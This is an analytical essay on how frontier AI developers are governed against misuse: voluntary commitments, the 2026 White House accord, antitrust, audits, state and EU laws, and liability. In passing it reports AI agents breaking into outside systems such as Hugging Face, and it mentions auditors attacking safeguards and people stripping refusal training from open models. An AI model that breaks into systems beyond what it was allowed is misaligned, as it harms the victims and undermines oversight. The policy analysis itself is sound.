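Recruitment reduces the advantage of defecting, one of the five factors, because a company that lacks a safeguard loses engineers to one that has it. This is plausible in an industry where companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei refers only to "practice X" and does not name the companies that changed, so outsiders cannot check how often it has worked.

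The spread of safety frameworks is the best public test of Amodei's account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's, as the account would predict. Most of the other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs around February 2025, the deadline that governments and companies had agreed on at a summit in Seoul. The summit probably deserves much of the credit for those later frameworks.

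The frameworks also differ in substance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of them share, such as plans for oversight inside and outside the company. But Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophic ones, and xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores much more than most developers do. It is now normal for leading developers to have a framework, but they have not agreed on which safeguards it should require.

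Weaker practices can spread too. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published similar clauses in February and April 2025. These dates fit a race to the bottom as well as the earlier dates fit a race to the top, though they don't prove that any company copied another.

There is some evidence that particular misuse safeguards spread between companies. Google's probes for Gemini resemble Anthropic's newer classifiers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted-access programs for security professionals. These safeguards save computing power or win back customers, so companies might have adopted them without any concern for reputation. Adoption of a safeguard that only costs money would be stronger evidence that reputation matters. Competition for recruits is also unlikely to do much to improve details that candidates never see, such as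 how many dangerous requests a classifier misses.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The government set no penalties for breaking them. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, both internally and with outside testers, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about dangers and report publicly on what their models could do.

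Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. This commitment is important for preventing misuse because criminals who stole the weights could run a model without most of its safeguards.

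A company may get a low score because it did not disclose work it had done, which is quite likely for security measures. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. A high score also does not show that the commitments changed anything, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as much without signing. Measuring the effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that made no commitments.

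The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their frameworks. xAI published a draft in time but missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version.

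The promise to stop has held up poorly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in Seoul, and within a year both had frameworks that allowed them to take their rivals' conduct into account. Anthropic also signed, but in February 2026 it removed its pause commitment because it did not want to stop alone. The fact that 16 companies had made the same promise evidently did not ease that worry, perhaps because each company set its own thresholds and nobody checked whether the others kept to theirs.

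The commitments did give critics an agreed standard to cite, rather than only their own preferences. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing enough about its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The late model card brought Google only some bad publicity.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

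The newest agreement came after a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined an earlier agreement in 2023, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

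Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
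4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so misuse is within the accord's scope. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, a requirement that mainly concerns models acting on their own. None of the layers specifies how dangerous a model must be before it needs a particular safeguard, or how much misuse a safeguard must stop. Two companies could therefore both comply while one blocked a much larger share of dangerous requests than the other.

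The fourth layer could still matter, because a board committee that hears directly from the testers would make their warnings harder for executives to ignore. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Times also reported that executives had pushed for faster testing. However, directors answer to shareholders, and they may also worry about losing ground to a rival.

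The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that AI companies should police themselves, leaving agencies such as the FBI to catch people who misuse the models. According to the accord, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. The signatories and the White House disagree about how much remains to be done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as already a success. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risks.

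The accord helps most with trust, since an outside auditor could assure each company that the others were keeping their word. But the auditor reports to the audited company's own board, so unless companies publish or share the results, rivals will learn only that an audit took place. The accord does little about exposure. A signatory that tightens its cyber filter can still lose customers to Chinese open-weight models, and the accord sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, as Gan emphasizes.

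The original text had no dates, so a company could have put off every step without breaking its commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some dates in early December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The list names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

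These dates make the companies' conduct easier to compare, because journalists can ask each one in January who its auditor is. But they don't include a deadline for finishing the audit, and each company still writes its own minimum standards. Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by giving outside evaluators a lasting place inside the company, though all of these steps remain voluntary.

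### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice. Meetings between competitors attract legal attention because companies can use them to agree on prices. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers are illegal whatever the reason. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

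An agreement to delay or withhold AI models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, so it may violate antitrust law even if the developers have good intentions. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court answered that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

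Agreements about misuse safeguards usually carry less antitrust risk than agreements about speed. Developers could adopt a common test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons while each decides on its own what to release and when. They could also warn each other about new attacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A shared list of banned customers would help with misusers who move from one developer to the next, but it would carry more risk because competitors that jointly refuse to serve someone may be taking part in an illegal boycott.

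Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even lawful cooperation. Askell and colleagues recommended joint safety research as long as it complied with that law, and pointed companies to official guidelines from 2000. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew those guidelines in December 2024.

### Proposals to permit cooperation

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should pause similar work too. Their four versions range from pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. In between, developers could sign an agreement or all hire the same auditor, who would tell the others when a model failed. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law one of the main obstacles. A shared auditor might reduce the problem because companies would have less need to share their plans with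 each other, but their agreement to pause could still raise antitrust concerns.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledges that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Existing law offers companies several ways to reduce the antitrust risk of working together. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favorable answer makes a government suit less likely, but private parties can still sue. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of registered joint research ventures, and the companies face smaller damages if they lose. The act would suit shared work on classifiers better than a joint delay. The Defense Production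 Act offers the strongest protection. The government used it in 2020 to shield medical suppliers from antitrust suits so they could coordinate during the pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption written for AI.

### When cooperation becomes a cartel

An exemption would help companies that want to be careful, but it could also help those that want less competition. In the earlier example of a two-week review, a developer lost much less if its rival also had to wait, because it kept its lead. Meanwhile, customers would pay for older models for another two weeks. A delay for safety and a delay arranged by a cartel have the same effect on sales, so regulators would have to look at what the companies did with the time and who decided when it ended.

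Companies can also use a common standard to avoid doing better. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and assured each other that they would not clean beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. AI developers could similarly agree on a "standard" misuse filter that none of them would improve on. An agreement that sets only a minimum avoids this because companies can still compete by exceeding it.

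Smaller companies also worry that the largest developers will write rules that no one else can afford to follow. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition. A $5 million outside audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but takes a tenth of the revenue of a company with $50 million. If the smaller company's models are no more dangerous than those anyone can already download, the audit protects its larger rivals more than it protects the public. Limiting such requirements to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but would also exempt the older open models that many attackers already use.

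## Audits and disclosure

A norm puts little pressure on a developer if nobody can tell whether the developer follows it. An audit, in which outsiders examine the company's claims and practices, can help show this. Disclosure laws serve a similar purpose by requiring developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Three American states have passed such laws since September 2025, and the European Union began enforcing its own in August 2026.

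### Why careful developers struggle to prove their care

Outsiders can easily see that a model refuses some dangerous requests, but it is much harder for them to find out how many it answers, how well the developer checks its users, or which employees could copy the weights. A careful developer therefore has trouble proving that it is careful, and a careless one can publish a policy that looks much the same. Economists call this problem asymmetric information. The classic account is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a faulty one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars stop selling them and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

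Suppose the $10 million safeguard from the earlier examples would bring a developer $15 million a year in extra business and easier hiring, as long as customers and recruits knew it was in use. If they have only the developer's own claims to rely on, the developer can secretly drop the safeguard, save $10 million and keep the $15 million. Customers who suspect this will stop paying for the claim, and then even an honest developer has no commercial reason to buy the safeguard.

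Now suppose that an audit costs $1 million and that careful developers always pass. A careful developer then nets $4 million. A careless one that passes with probability *f* expects to net 15*f* − 1 million dollars, which is less than $4 million only if *f* is below one-third. The audit can therefore make some mistakes and still leave careful developers better off, but not if it passes half of the careless ones.

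Better information does not by itself create a reward for safeguards. If customers would pay only $5 million for a safeguard that mostly protects other people, even a perfect audit would confirm that nobody had bought it. An audit of misuse safeguards therefore needs someone with a reason to act on the result, such as a regulator that can impose fines or a rival that will keep its own filter strict once it knows others are doing the same.

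### What a misuse audit would check

An auditor would probably start with the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, so the auditor needs a version with as few safeguards as possible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access for outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice for developers includes such a version and internal data such as the model's activations. The auditor would also confirm that the developer had tested the model it released, since critics complained that OpenAI had sometimes tested intermediate versions.

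Next, the auditor would try to get past the safeguards. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% would succeed takes about 3,000 failed attempts. Even then, the auditor would know little about how a skilled attacker would do, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and tries something different. The auditor should also send legitimate requests, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

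Access records show who has used the model and what the developer did about suspicious accounts. An auditor could take a random sample of customers in a trusted-access program, check that each is who they claim to be, and see whether people banned for abuse have come back under other names. To test the security of the weights, the auditor would ask who can copy them and hire specialists to try to steal them.

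Finally, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its published policy. This requires dated internal records, which might show that a model crossed a danger threshold weeks before its safeguards were ready. If the developer relaxed a safeguard under a competitor clause, the auditor could examine what evidence the developer had about its rivals.

Outside reviewers have done parts of this work. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks from its models, the company gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR had earlier corrected the impression that it was an official watchdog, writing in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything." Most evaluators see less than METR did in that review, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External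 Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that they often work with limited access, information and time.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) was the first of the state laws and has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, as do the first duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois passed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws.

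All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased weights. They must publish a summary of each new model's risk assessments by the day it launches. They must also follow their own frameworks, and a state can fine them if they don't.

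The launch-day rule addresses the delayed safety reports of 2025. If Google and xAI now published model cards weeks after a launch, they would probably be breaking California law. The framework rule lets the state enforce promises that used to be voluntary, but it may also encourage companies to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

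The laws cover only a small part of misuse. They define a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition includes expert-level help with biological and chemical weapons, but it excludes fraud and sexual images unless they do damage on that scale. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the laws seem to leave out an attack that a criminal directs closely, however much it costs the victims.

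The definition is stricter than some of the companies' own policies on one point. It excludes the risk from information that people can easily find in sources other than AI models, so a developer cannot use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answers.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If people are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most types of incident become reportable only after they have caused serious harm. The theft of model weights, for example, must be reported only if it has led to death or injury. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and outsiders will see only anonymous annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

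Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though California and New York considered them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed a draft that would have required audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. New York's law included a yearly audit when the governor first signed it, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, but amendments removed it. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

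From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so rivals can read it, whereas auditors under the White House accord report to the company's own board. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, which protects its secrets but slows the audit.

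### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As adopted in 2024, the act presumed that a model was in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

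The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act also binds companies that don't sign. A signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. At least once a year, it must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

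Signatories to the code must bring in independent outside evaluators unless they have shown that the model is as safe as an existing one, or can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could be important while there are few qualified evaluators. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

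The code also requires frameworks to be state of the art. If one developer finds a better way to block misuse, the others may have to match it, which is the reverse of a competitor clause. Under the code, advances that merit wider use include methods that achieve the same safety more efficiently, or that reduce biological risks without blocking useful medical work. A classifier that adds 1% to computing costs could therefore become the expected minimum if the AI Office decides that it is.

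Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes, impose fines and have models taken off the market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out these powers article by article. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has only 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

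| | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
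| EU | Enforceable since August 2026 | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Fines compared with revenue

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. The largest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois, $3 million, equals about two hours of that revenue. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the EU maximum, which would be about $390 million for OpenAI, or 11 days' revenue.

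The state fines are too small to outweigh a strong commercial reason to hurry. In the earlier example, delaying a launch by three weeks to finish a safety report cost the developer $63 million. A first violation would cost at most $1 million in any of the three states, so a developer that cared only about profit would launch and pay the fine. It would delay the launch if it thought the chance of a $390 million fine from the Commission was above 16%. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the offense and is unlikely to impose the maximum for a late report.

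Companies may still care more about being found in violation than about the fine. A state's lawsuit over a broken safety promise would worry business customers and shareholders and give other developers a reason to doubt that company's word. Employees often know about a dropped safeguard long before an auditor arrives, and California and Illinois protect those who report violations. Both states also require large developers to let employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

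### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But a developer that dislikes an honest report can hire a different auditor the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants normally choose and pay their auditors. The researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from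 a central fund and sent a second team to recheck about a fifth of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than a better choice of firms.

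If the 7% were all real violators, about 88% of the plants that broke the particle limit passed their audits. In the earlier example, an audit stopped rewarding care once a third of careless developers could pass. By that standard, Gujarat's usual system would have been useless, but one that cut the violators' pass rate by 80%, to about 18%, would have been good enough.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which part of the reform mattered most. But AI regulators could copy most of the reform. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their AI laws, and could collect auditors' fees the same way. A second team could repeat a fifth of the first team's attacks on a model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal for a system that would rate and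 assign evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder with AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while the Illinois law will cover perhaps ten companies, and few organizations can test a frontier model properly. An auditor with six possible clients would risk losing too much business by upsetting one, unless somebody else decides who gets the work. The Gujarat auditors could also compare a measurement with a legal limit. Auditors of misuse safeguards have no agreed limit, so a lenient auditor could pass a weak filter without falsifying anything.

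### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss a great deal in an industry where companies release several models a year. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, from an organization such as METR, lasting access to the company much like an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. By November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. He wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers, which have so far promised only to hire auditors under the accord.

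Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a visiting auditor would miss. If a manager loosens a misuse classifier after customers complain, an evaluator who reads the same messages as the staff may see it happen. An auditor who visits once a year would find only the new setting and perhaps a memo justifying it. Embedded evaluators would also have more time than the few days that outside testers now get before a launch.

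Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have a legal right to see the bank's records and can order it to change course, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could end the arrangement if it became too awkward. New York may come closer to the banking model in time, because its AI law gives enforcement work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can also write new rules.

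Even bank supervisors, who can force changes, don't always prevent a bank failure. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators who can't force changes would have to rely on publicity, and a company may insist on reviewing what they publish.

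Evaluators also have to stay independent and secure. People who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see things as the staff do, and some will hope for a job there. METR at least has other sources of money. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Outsiders with an employee's access also give thieves another way to reach a developer's secrets. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

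### Procedure, risk and pace

Critics often object that audits check procedures more than risk. In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether a developer followed the law and the framework it wrote for itself. Suppose one company promises to block 99% of the attacks in a standard test and blocks 97%, while another promises "appropriate safeguards" and blocks 70%. Only the first has broken its promise, although the second company's model is ten times as likely to let an attack through. A customer or journalist who looked only at the audit results would think the second company's model was safer.

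Auditors could measure every company against the same standard, but nobody has agreed on one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a regulatory plan from OpenAI for describing the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. If detailed scores were published, criminals could read them too, so it may be better to give the details to a regulator and publish only whether the model met the standard.

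Audits also do not limit how fast developers move, and in Gan's model better safety work even leads labs to speed up. Amodei seems to accept that audits cannot limit speed, since his outline for legislation lists speed limits separately from audits and embedded evaluators.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to pass an audit before launching a model, a requirement that could slow launches. Illinois requires an audit once a year, regardless of when the developer releases models, so a developer could release and replace a model before an auditor had looked at how it was tested.

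## Liability and insurance

An audit can reveal that a developer dropped a safeguard, but liability makes the developer pay for the resulting harm by letting victims sue for their losses. In the worked example, a $10 million safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. If liability raised the developer's share of that harm from 5% to 60%, the safeguard would save the company $30 million, more than it costs. But if adding the safeguard also shifted $30 million of profit to a rival, its total cost would be $40 million, and a developer that cared only about profit would still refuse it.

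Liability usually applies to the rival too. If both developers bear 60% of the harm, each is $20 million better off when both adopt the safeguard than when neither does, but either could gain another $10 million by dropping it while the other kept it. Raising the share from 5% to 60% therefore turns a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. A norm that cost a defector slightly more than $10 million in lost staff and customers would resolve it. If the developers bore only 30% of the harm, that loss would have to be slightly more than $25 million.

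### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A developer that refused to spend $10 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm would be negligent under this test.

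Negligence liability can be a strong incentive to take care because a careful developer owes nothing, even if someone misuses its model. Adopting the safeguard saves the developer an expected $100 million a year in liability, which is more than the $40 million the safeguard costs when the developer has a rival. This assumes that victims always sue and win. If they won compensation from a careless developer only 30% of the time, the safeguard would save $30 million, which is less than it costs.

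Courts rarely have such figures, and Trout notes that they mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. This weakens negligence law in a race to the bottom, since no developer looks careless for lacking a safeguard that nobody else has. But judges can reject a whole industry's standard. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand found tugboat owners liable for not supplying radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, although most owners did not supply them.

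Strict liability makes a company pay for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for new safeguards that courts do not yet expect, and to withhold a model if no safeguard works well enough. It also has to pay for harm from misuse that it could not reasonably have prevented.

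Product liability covers injuries from defective products. In principle, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, but American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is much like asking about negligence. Courts have also not settled when AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

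### Developers that cannot pay

A court cannot collect more money than a developer has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard analysis of this limit. Someone who could not pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it or insure against it.

A developer with $500 million in assets can lose only that amount, even if it is strictly liable for the $5 billion disaster in the worked example. Cutting the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% saves it at most $5 million a year in expected damages, so it won't spend $10 million on the safeguard. It would need more than $1 billion in assets before strict liability changed its decision. Under negligence it would need only slightly more than $500 million, because a developer that adopted the safeguard would not be liable if the disaster still happened. The safeguard would therefore remove the whole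 2% chance of losing its assets to damages.

Trout considered whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could have paid. Many startups probably could not, and OpenAI might have depended on investors to rescue it. The largest startups have since become richer, Anthropic partly through its record stock-market listing.

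Trout concludes that competition for customers and overconfidence distort the big developers' decisions more than any inability to pay for damages. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But the worst kinds of misuse could cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If someone used AI to start a comparable pandemic, a developer with $1 trillion could pay for only about 6% of the American losses.

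### When a criminal causes the harm

Suing an AI developer over misuse is harder than suing over an accident because someone else committed the crime. American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from a third person. One exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

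A developer can also argue that the criminal's choice breaks the causal link between the model and the harm. This defense is weaker when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its master key on the front desk cannot easily blame the burglar who uses it. Misuse safeguards exist to stop crimes, so a victim can argue that the developer should have expected the crime.

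The victim normally also has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A developer can then argue in its defense that a rival would have released a model anyway and the criminal would have used that one instead. If courts accepted this defense from every developer, two careless developers could each escape liability by pointing to the other's model.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that a plaintiff must prove which company caused the harm. In 1980, the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of the drug DES, although she could not prove which one had made the pills her mother took. Each company's payment depended on its share of the market. The companies had all sold the same drug, however, while AI models differ in what they can do and which requests they refuse.

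### Open-weight models

Evidence is especially scarce when a criminal runs a private copy of an open-weight model, because the developer has no record of the requests. Suppose investigators can identify the model behind 60% of crimes committed through a developer's own service, but only 5% of those committed with private copies. Even if developers had to pay for all the harm traced to their models, a developer that kept its model on its own service would pay for 60% of the harm, while one whose model was misused through private copies would pay for 5%. In the worked example, the first developer would buy the $10 million safeguard and the second would not. Liability could therefore have the least effect on open-weight models, which are the hardest to control.

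The criminal may also have altered the model. American product law usually excuses a manufacturer for substantial later changes to its product that it could not foresee. But people routinely strip refusal training from open models, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this. The court would probably have to examine what the developer did before release, such as whether it filtered hazardous training data or tested versions retrained for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

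### The comparison with gun makers

Guns raise a similar question about who should pay when a customer uses a legal product to commit a crime. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against American gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue, for example, a dealer who supplied a gun to someone the dealer should have known was likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns.

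Families of children killed in the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used the marketing exception to sue Remington, the rifle's maker. In 2022, its insurers agreed to pay $73 million. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously blocked Mexico's suit over guns that traffickers took across the border, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales.

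Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from suits over what other people post. AI developers do not have the same assured protection, because courts have not settled whether the law covers text that a model generates.

A developer that sells access through an API is in some ways more like a gun dealer than a gun maker, because it can see each request and stop serving a dangerous customer. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the maker, because it can't track the model after release. If Congress copied the gun law for AI, victims might still be able to sue developers that monitor their users, but have almost no claim against developers that can't monitor them.

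### Lawsuits over ChatGPT users' crimes

Several lawsuits are testing whether an AI developer must protect third parties from its users. The most prominent concern a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured dozens. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, and the province is also a plaintiff, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

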